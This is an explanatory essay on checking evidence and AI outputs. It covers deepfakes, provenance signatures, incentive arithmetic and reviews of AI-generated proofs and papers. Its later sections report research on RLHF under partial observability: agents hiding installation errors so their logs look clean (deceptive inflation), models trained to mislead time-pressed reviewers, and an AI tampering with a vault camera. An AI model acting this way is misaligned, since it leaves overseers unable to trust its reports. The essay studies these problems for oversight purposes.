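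If someone correctly identifies 55% of real clips and 55% of fake ones, her opinion that a clip looks real multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. The roofer's tidy invoice was equally weak evidence. If she is right 65% of the time for each type, the multiplier is about 1.9.

These results may understate how well people can identify fakes in ordinary life, where they can ask who posted a clip and whether anyone else filmed the same event. But the studies used fakes from older generators, and today's fakes are more convincing. For both reasons, the association should spend less effort examining how a video looks and more finding out where it came from.

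### What a signature proves

Provenance is a checkable record of where and when a piece of evidence was made, and by what device or person. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard called Content Credentials for attaching such records to files. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing software can add further signed records. Anyone who receives the picture can compute the hash again, check the signatures and decide whether to trust the signers.

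A valid credential is good evidence that nobody has changed the picture since the camera signed it, but not that the scene was real. The roofer's photograph of the strip of felt he moved from place to place would have valid credentials, and so might a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated roof.

The signing device can also have faults. In September 2025, a photographer found that he could make a Nikon Z6III sign an image from a file without credentials by using the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates. Honest pictures often have no credentials, because many cameras don't add them and many websites strip them out, so a missing credential is weak evidence of a fake.

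Ordinary signatures have another weakness, because software can sign thousands of documents with a valid key while nobody is at the device. *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) describes a system meant to produce a signature only when a live person is present. All three authors work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the system.

To tag a file, the phone computes the file's hash and then uses its motion sensors for about a second to look for the tiny movements of a human hand. If the software classifies the movements as human, a secure chip in the phone signs the hash. Tagging takes 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. Anyone can later check that the file matches the signature and that the signing key is on A-Tag's register.

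If all the components work as intended, a valid tag proves that a live person was present when the phone signed that exact file. Gharib and colleagues state that the tag doesn't identify the person, show that they read, understood or made the file, or give a trusted time for the signing. They also state that it doesn't establish that the content is correct. For example, a roofer who holds the phone while tagging "felt laid" gets a valid tag whether or not he laid any.

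The presence check seems accurate in ordinary use. Gharib and colleagues cite earlier tests with a false acceptance rate of 0.015% in 61,000 attempts on Android phones, or about nine errors, and none in 40,000 attempts on iPhones. Their experiments measured speed and whether A-Tag could recognise altered images, not how well the check resists a determined attacker with a mechanical hand. Gharib and colleagues also assume that nobody can tamper with the check's software. An independent team would need to test both that resistance and that assumption.

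An attacker could avoid these difficulties by paying someone to hold the phone. The prototype allows ten tagging requests a minute, so one person could tag 600 files an hour without opening any of them.

Websites often compress or resize images, which changes the hash and makes the exact check fail. A-Tag therefore offers an optional check for whether two images look alike. In most tests, this recovered the match for over 99% of altered images. But Gharib and colleagues warn that a small, local edit may also pass. Someone could perhaps paint felt into one corner of a tagged photograph and still get a match.

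### If recordings stop keeping people honest

The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings supply evidence and also make testimony more reliable in two ways. People can use a recording to correct a false report, which she calls acute correction. Speakers also take more care to be truthful and accurate because they know that a recording may exist. She calls this passive regulation, and it works even when nobody plays a recording.

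Suppose the roofer saves £300 by leaving out the felt, and must repay the £300 plus a penalty if someone catches him. If the probability of being caught is *c*, cheating pays unless the penalty is greater than

£300 × (1 − *c*) / *c*

If doorbell cameras cover enough of the street to give the roofer a 50% chance of being caught, a £300 penalty is enough to deter him. If fakes become so common that the association ignores doorbell footage and relies only on the surveyor, who visits one roof in twenty, the penalty has to be £5,700. The roofer's word has become less trustworthy even though nobody has faked a recording of his work.

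If Rini is right, we can't simply go back to trusting witnesses when we stop trusting recordings, since some of our trust in witnesses depended on the recordings. This is a serious problem for the idea that synthetic media will make human witnesses more valuable, because an AI agent might need their reports more but have less reason to trust them.

Joshua Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that people have been faking photographs since the early days of photography. In his view, recordings have always been trustworthy partly because of social practices, such as the standards of photographers and editors, and people can adapt those practices to new fakes. This is a good reason to doubt that all recordings will become worthless. Footage from a known camera, kept by an identifiable person who can answer questions about it, could still deter the roofer, though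 an anonymous clip probably won't.

Doubt about recordings can also help liars. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this with more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians keep support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen a video of it. The researchers ran these experiments before today's video generators appeared.

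Passive regulation can also come from unannounced visits. The roofer has the same reason to be honest if he thinks the surveyor may arrive while the slates are off. If she visited one job in four, a penalty of £900 would be enough, and neither of them would have to prove that a video was real.

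## Which AI outputs can people check?

Checking an AI system's output can be much easier than producing it. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 could try the prime numbers in order, and would fail 23 times before reaching 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. But if an AI system states that 8,641 has no such factors, a reviewer using the same method has to rule out 24 primes, which is as much work as finding it out in the first place.

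An answer is easy to check when it contains its own evidence. But many claims about AI work are claims that something is absent, such as bugs in a program or important omissions from a summary. One counterexample refutes such a claim, so a reviewer may reject bad work quickly. Accepting good work is harder, because finding no fault is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

### Six tests

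Six tests help to predict whether a person can check a given output:

1. Access to the evidence. A reviewer can compare a summary with the original document, but no file shows whether there is felt under the slates.
2. Delay before the truth shows. This ranges from seconds to years.
3. Divisibility into parts. This helps most when correct parts guarantee a correct whole.
4. Skill required. A mistake may be in plain sight and still be invisible to anyone but a specialist.
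5. Volume. A person who could check any one of a thousand outputs may be unable to check them all.
6. Whether the system shapes what the reviewer sees. An agent that writes its own progress report chooses which of its mistakes to mention.

Catalini and colleagues' cost formula covers only two of the six factors, the delay and the skill. The table applies all six to typical cases. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer.

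| Output | Evidence | Delay | Parts | Skill | Volume | Can the system shape the view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a document | The whole document | None | Each statement, but finding omissions means reading everything | Ordinary reading, for most documents | As long as the document | Yes, by what it leaves out |
| Function with unit tests | Code and test results | Seconds | Yes, test by test | Some programming | Small | Yes, if it also wrote the tests |
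| Large code change | The code, but not how people will use it | Days to years | Partly, because the parts interact | Expert | Thousands of lines | Yes, by how it describes the change |
| Proof | All on the page | Minutes by computer, months by hand | Yes, step by step | Specialist | One page to over a thousand | Somewhat, by skipping steps |
| Medical recommendation | The patient's record, but nothing that nobody wrote down | Days to years | Partly | Expert | Short, but there are many | Yes, by which findings it mentions |
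| Forecast | Past data only | Until the date arrives | The assumptions, but not the outcome | High to judge early, low to score later | Small | Yes, by its choice of assumptions |
| Claim to have done a physical task | Only on site | Minutes, for someone who is there | Yes, until something covers the work | Low for "done", high for "done well" | One site at a time | Yes, by its choice of photographs |

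Failing one test can make an output uncheckable. Anyone looking at a roof could tell within a minute whether it has felt on it, but a clerk at a desk can't see the roof. People can also change some of these entries. If the reviewer writes the unit tests and hides them from the system, the system has much less influence over the results.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

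A proof should suit a human reviewer because all the evidence is on the page and can be checked step by step. A computer can also check the steps if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language designed for writing checkable proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results OpenAI published came with a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

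OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the errors. OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

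Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this figure isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 papers carefully in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean version.

If each family has one main result, there are about 216 main results to check. If an expert needed a week for each, one person would take more than four years to check what the model produced with about 650 hours (27 days) of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many people could share the work, but they would all have to be specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Even specialists struggled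 with some of the October manuscripts. Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them.

The size of a release seems to have affected what OpenAI was willing to vouch for. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier and much smaller release, the company said it had helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. It described the 722 manuscripts in the later release as raw research data.

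A Lean check does much of the skilled work, but a person still has to judge whether the Lean statement means what the paper claims. Lean would accept almost any theorem about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, because no such numbers exist, so there can be no counterexample. Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

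A similar mismatch had already occurred with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, which it released in September. By its account, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. The result therefore probably stands, but readers who trusted the paper's argument because of the Lean check were relying on an argument that Lean had not checked.

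Sometimes outsiders can't see the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee sensibly wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, but other mathematicians can't check it until then.

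### Two papers and the people who knew the answer

No computer can decide whether a research paper answers its question convincingly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so were best placed to judge, then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a conference.

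They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they had tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. Another run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the original authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably didn't decide the outcome, because the agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems and did not recommend acceptance in dozens of rounds. A more serious limitation is that the researchers could study only two papers, because each review took an expert days.

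The graders could finish in days because they had already spent months on the same question. Counting those months, checking the agent's output did not take much less work than producing it. Someone who asks an agent a question that nobody has studied will not find reviewers who are this well prepared.

Conference reviewers have less time and often less expertise, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and the other rejects half of those, each accepts an eighth of all papers that the other rejects, so they disagree on a quarter.

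A developer can also exploit this randomness. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to mention the rejections. Sutherland made a related complaint about the mathematics manuscripts. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

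### Approving a clean log

The original authors in that study could read the finished papers, but someone supervising an agent often has only partial observability, seeing just a log of its work.

Suppose the housing association tests two agents that install software on its computers. Agent A succeeds 70% of the time and shows its errors, while Agent B succeeds 50% of the time and discards every error message. The reviewer treats any log without errors as a success, and so approves all of Agent B's installations, including the half that failed.

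| Out of 100 jobs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful installations | 70 | 50 |
| Failures with an error in the log | 30 | 0 |
| Failures with a clean log | 0 | 50 |
| Approvals | 70 | 100 |

The reviewer approves the worse agent, B, more often. Training a model on these approvals therefore favours B's behaviour. Developers commonly use a similar process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, the developer builds a reward model that predicts their preferences, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

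Being more suspicious of clean logs does not solve the problem. Even if the reviewer believes that only half of them come from successful installations, a clean log is still a better sign than an error message, and B still has more clean logs. The reviewer could instead ask for evidence that a failed installation can't easily produce, for instance by requiring the agent to start the new program and use it.

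Random checks can also help if the penalty is large enough. If the reviewer tests one clean log in ten, B loses on average 5 of its 100 approvals. The reviewer would have to deduct more than 5 further points for each hidden failure found to bring B's score below A's 70.

### Two ways to look good

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analyze the general case in which people give feedback on things they can only partly see. In their model, the AI system sees the full state of the world at every step, while the reviewer sees only some observations, such as a log, and forms a belief about what happened from those. When comparing two logs, the reviewer tends to prefer the one that suggests the better outcome, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the reviewer had seen everything.

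Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF rewards the AI system for increasing how good the reviewer expects a course of events to be after seeing the log, not how good it really is. This result assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Write J for a policy's average value of G, and J_obs for its average value of G_obs. The reviewer overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, counting zero whenever there is no such error, then

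J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

With success worth 1 and failure worth 0, agent A has J = 0.7 and no errors of either kind, so J_obs is also 0.7. Agent B has J = 0.5 and E⁺ = 0.5, so J_obs is 1.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is really best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the reviewer overestimates it more.
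- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. The reviewer underestimates it less, but the real results are worse.

Agent B shows deceptive inflation relative to A. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with an agent that installs NumPy, a Python package. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so a suspicious reviewer may think the agent skipped it. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove the installation happened, but the reviewer would rather not read pages of output. If the reviewer is suspicious enough, the agent learns through RLHF to produce those pages anyway.

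The main theorem states that if the policy that looks best to the reviewer isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

This follows from the equation above. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the policy that is actually best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Deceptive inflation is a higher E⁺ with a higher J_obs, and overjustification is a lower E⁻ with a lower J.

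The theorem doesn't give the probability that RLHF will go wrong in a real product. It applies even if the AI system doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because the definitions refer only to the reviewer's errors and the results. Lang and colleagues note that the gap would disappear if the reviewer knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly. For example, a reviewer who knew that B hid half its jobs' failures would not be impressed by its clean logs, though that reviewer would hardly need the logs.

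Their examples also show that the right amount of trust depends on the task. In one, an agent may hide a failed installation of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. A successful installation leaves a message, but silence could mean either that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. If the reviewer is too willing to assume that it never tried, the agent learns to hide failures. In the NumPy example, the problem arises when the reviewer trusts silence too little. Telling all reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore reduce deceptive inflation but increase overjustification.

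RLHF might work better if developers accounted for what the reviewer could see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with an artificial reviewer whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four, and the adjusted version found it in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, because the feedback in that simulation did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

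The fourth case failed for the same reason. Once CUDA was installed, the reviewer saw the same message whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the reviewer's choices couldn't show how much they disliked the suppression. More comparisons would not have helped. Real developers also don't know exactly what their reviewers believe, though Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about those beliefs do little harm when the feedback is otherwise informative enough.

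### More convincing, but no more correct

A well-known experiment with real people seemed to confirm the danger. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models of the time to answer questions about long stories and argue for the answers, and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

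Training the models raised human approval of their outputs by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, on questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
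| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the programs had become harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their tests, and some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The models had been rewarded for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, so they had learned to pass much the same kind of check that people make when they are short of time.

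Later work weakened the result for the stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

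Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer model that could read the full stories, gave the reward model the full stories too, and made the set-up more realistic in other ways. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. With the newer model but the stories still cut as before, accuracy hardly improved, so access to the full stories made a large difference.

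Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three versions. For the programs, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged code that was hard to read. They did not test whether fixing this would change the result. Wen's team told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design, but Wen's paper doesn't mention this, and Chandna and colleagues think it was a bug.

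The experiment's critics don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people. Their criticism makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary RLHF but still fairly good evidence about partial observability, because the reward model scored arguments without access to the stories they were about. The human evaluators also made real errors. With three minutes and the full text, they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models trained this way.

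### The diamond in the vault

Since the AI system in Lang's model sees everything, one remedy is to let the reviewer ask it what happened, but getting an honest answer is difficult. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Some of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so its owners judge plans by their expected results. The system's predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People say which videos look good, and the system carries out a plan whose video they would like.

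One plan keeps a thief out, while another lets the thief take a diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the two videos are identical, people who judge only the videos have no basis for preferring the first plan.

More cameras would make such tricks harder, and Christiano and colleagues favor independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. A more capable system might find a plan that fools every camera, and it would be dangerous to rely on adding more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

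Their alternative uses information the predictor has already computed. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor presumably has to represent the picture in front of the lens somewhere in its calculations, and this information is called its latent knowledge. The owners could train another part of the system, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

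People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this could produce. A direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out, in terms people understand. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the plan and watching the video. When people can tell what happened, both give the same answers, so the training data can't distinguish them. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, only the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone.

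Mistakes in the training data favour a human simulator over an honest direct translator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels by copying their mistakes, while the translator matches only 990.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already models the situation. They don't claim that training would usually produce the human simulator, but they wanted a method that would succeed even in the worst case. A method that falls short of this demanding standard might still work well on real systems. But it is reasonable to want more than plausibility when people could not tell from the answers that the method had failed.

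Researchers hoped in 2021 for significant progress within a year on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how the Alignment Research Center has also looked for ways to tell whether a model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there or because the camera has been tampered with. The method would detect when a model reaches a familiar prediction in an unfamiliar way, so people would not have to trust the model's answers.

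Even a complete solution would recover only what a system has observed or worked out. If a robot had laid the slates, it might have a record of the felt that an honest reporter could pass on, but the housing association's agent has no such record.

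## Do human reviewers catch errors in practice?

A reviewer can see all the evidence needed to catch a mistake and still approve it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Each request should be fairly easy to check, because the command is usually short. But a developer may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

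Users accepted 93% of requests at the time of that post and 97% by August 2026. These figures alone don't show that anyone was careless, because if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. To measure attention, researchers need to include a request that the reviewer clearly should refuse.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

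Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier model decides, in the user's place, whether to allow or block each action. The company reports the total number of actions each side blocked and the number that only one side blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
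| **Auto mode allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in auto mode doing well. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose her own database may read more carefully than someone a vendor is paying to take part in a study. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more careful if it had any effect.

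A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so we also need to know how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report this for the August experiment. In earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what its user wanted, a higher miss rate than in the August experiment.

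Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

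### What the testers added

If a company had used both checks and stopped any command that either one blocked, it would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone caught 89.0%, so the 1,053 people would have added six catches.

The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught 13.6%, or about 16, if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's. These commands were apparently harder for people too, and AI systems that check each other can have the same problem of shared blind spots. If all the trials were independent, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But many testers may have seen the same few commands, in which case one or two difficult ones could explain it.

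Even 16 extra catches would have raised joint detection only to 90.5%. People added so little mainly because they caught few dangerous commands overall. A reviewer who caught 80% of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have caught about 93 of the 116 it missed and raised joint detection to 97.8%. The experiment therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much an attentive reviewer could add.

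It also leaves out errors where the user has information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic examined the real actions that its classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the saved history of the code. The classifier has to infer the user's intent, which the user already knows. Reviewers don't need this kind of knowledge to judge a clearly dangerous command in somebody else's test environment. Anthropic says that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

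### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

The testers' result might apply only to coding agents. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is much broader, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

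The average conceals a large difference, which is visible in two tasks from a single study that used the same design for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, combining people with AI helped when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That would explain why bird-watchers gained from using a less accurate system, while people who could hardly recognise fake reviews overruled a system that usually recognised them.

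In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision. This matters when applying the result to Claude Code. If either the person or the classifier can block a command, the pair will catch at least as many dangerous commands as the classifier does alone. A careless person can make the pair worse only by blocking more harmless commands. If the agent had stopped only when both objected, it would have stopped 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13%. So a weak reviewer can still be worth having where a missed error does serious harm, a false alarm does little, and the reviewer can only block actions.

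Most of these experiments used AI systems that are now old, and about 85% of the measured effects came from tasks where people chose from fixed options. When people created something instead, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, which excludes witnesses such as the roofer, who supply facts the AI doesn't have.

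Newer trials with language models fit the pattern fairly well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance in a later trial, and that the benefits may be greater when physicians have training in AI or the software is part of a collaborative workflow.

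In the 2024 trial, someone had examined the patients, decided which findings mattered and written them down before the model saw the cases. The model's high score is therefore good evidence that it can judge a case, but little evidence that it can collect the facts for one.

### Plans and permissions

Vaccaro and colleagues think people and AI would do better if each did the parts of a task they were best at, though only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. Claude Code users' behaviour offers a hint about which parts to give people. Anthropic reports that they reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

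One explanation is that people know enough to judge a plan. A developer may not know what an obscure command will do, but she knows what she wants the program to do and can tell when a plan doesn't match. She also sees plans less often than permission requests, and at a natural pause in her work. If this is right, the housing association's manager should approve the agent's rules for paying roofers and review unusual bills, but shouldn't have to approve every payment.

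But the rejection rates could differ just as much if people read permission requests and plans equally carefully. Most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, while a plan has many parts and may often need changes. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counts as a rejection, so the 39% may include people who liked a plan but wanted to add a step. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. Researchers could test whether people review plans better by planting a harmful step in a plan and counting how many users object, as Anthropic did with commands.

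Approving the plan can't be the only safeguard, because an agent may depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But someone who approves a plan to tidy up old files has not approved a command that deletes the wrong folder. Human approval of plans therefore works best with an automated check on the agent's actions.

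Many users have stopped answering permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had rules so broad that they allowed almost any command.

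### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The bias was smaller among experienced radiologists but still large. The most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong, while the least experienced group went from 80% to 20%.

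Training in AI may not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Physicians diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average accuracy of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If both groups averaged 84.9% on the three cases where both had sound advice, the second group scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the first.

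Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they had been without it. The same review notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when a reviewer most needs to be sceptical.

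Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how often the physicians would have followed bad advice.

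Anchoring means that people's judgements shift towards a figure or opinion they have already seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. People had no reason to think the wheel's number was relevant, so anchoring can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the machine. A clerk at the housing association who reads "£1,400, reasonable" may settle on £1,300 for a repair she would otherwise have priced at £900.

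Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something, fades with time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like the same effect, but it could have another cause. Testers who approved requests without reading them would have reached their fiftieth request sooner, so those who saw the dangerous command late may have included more careless testers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment for the swap.

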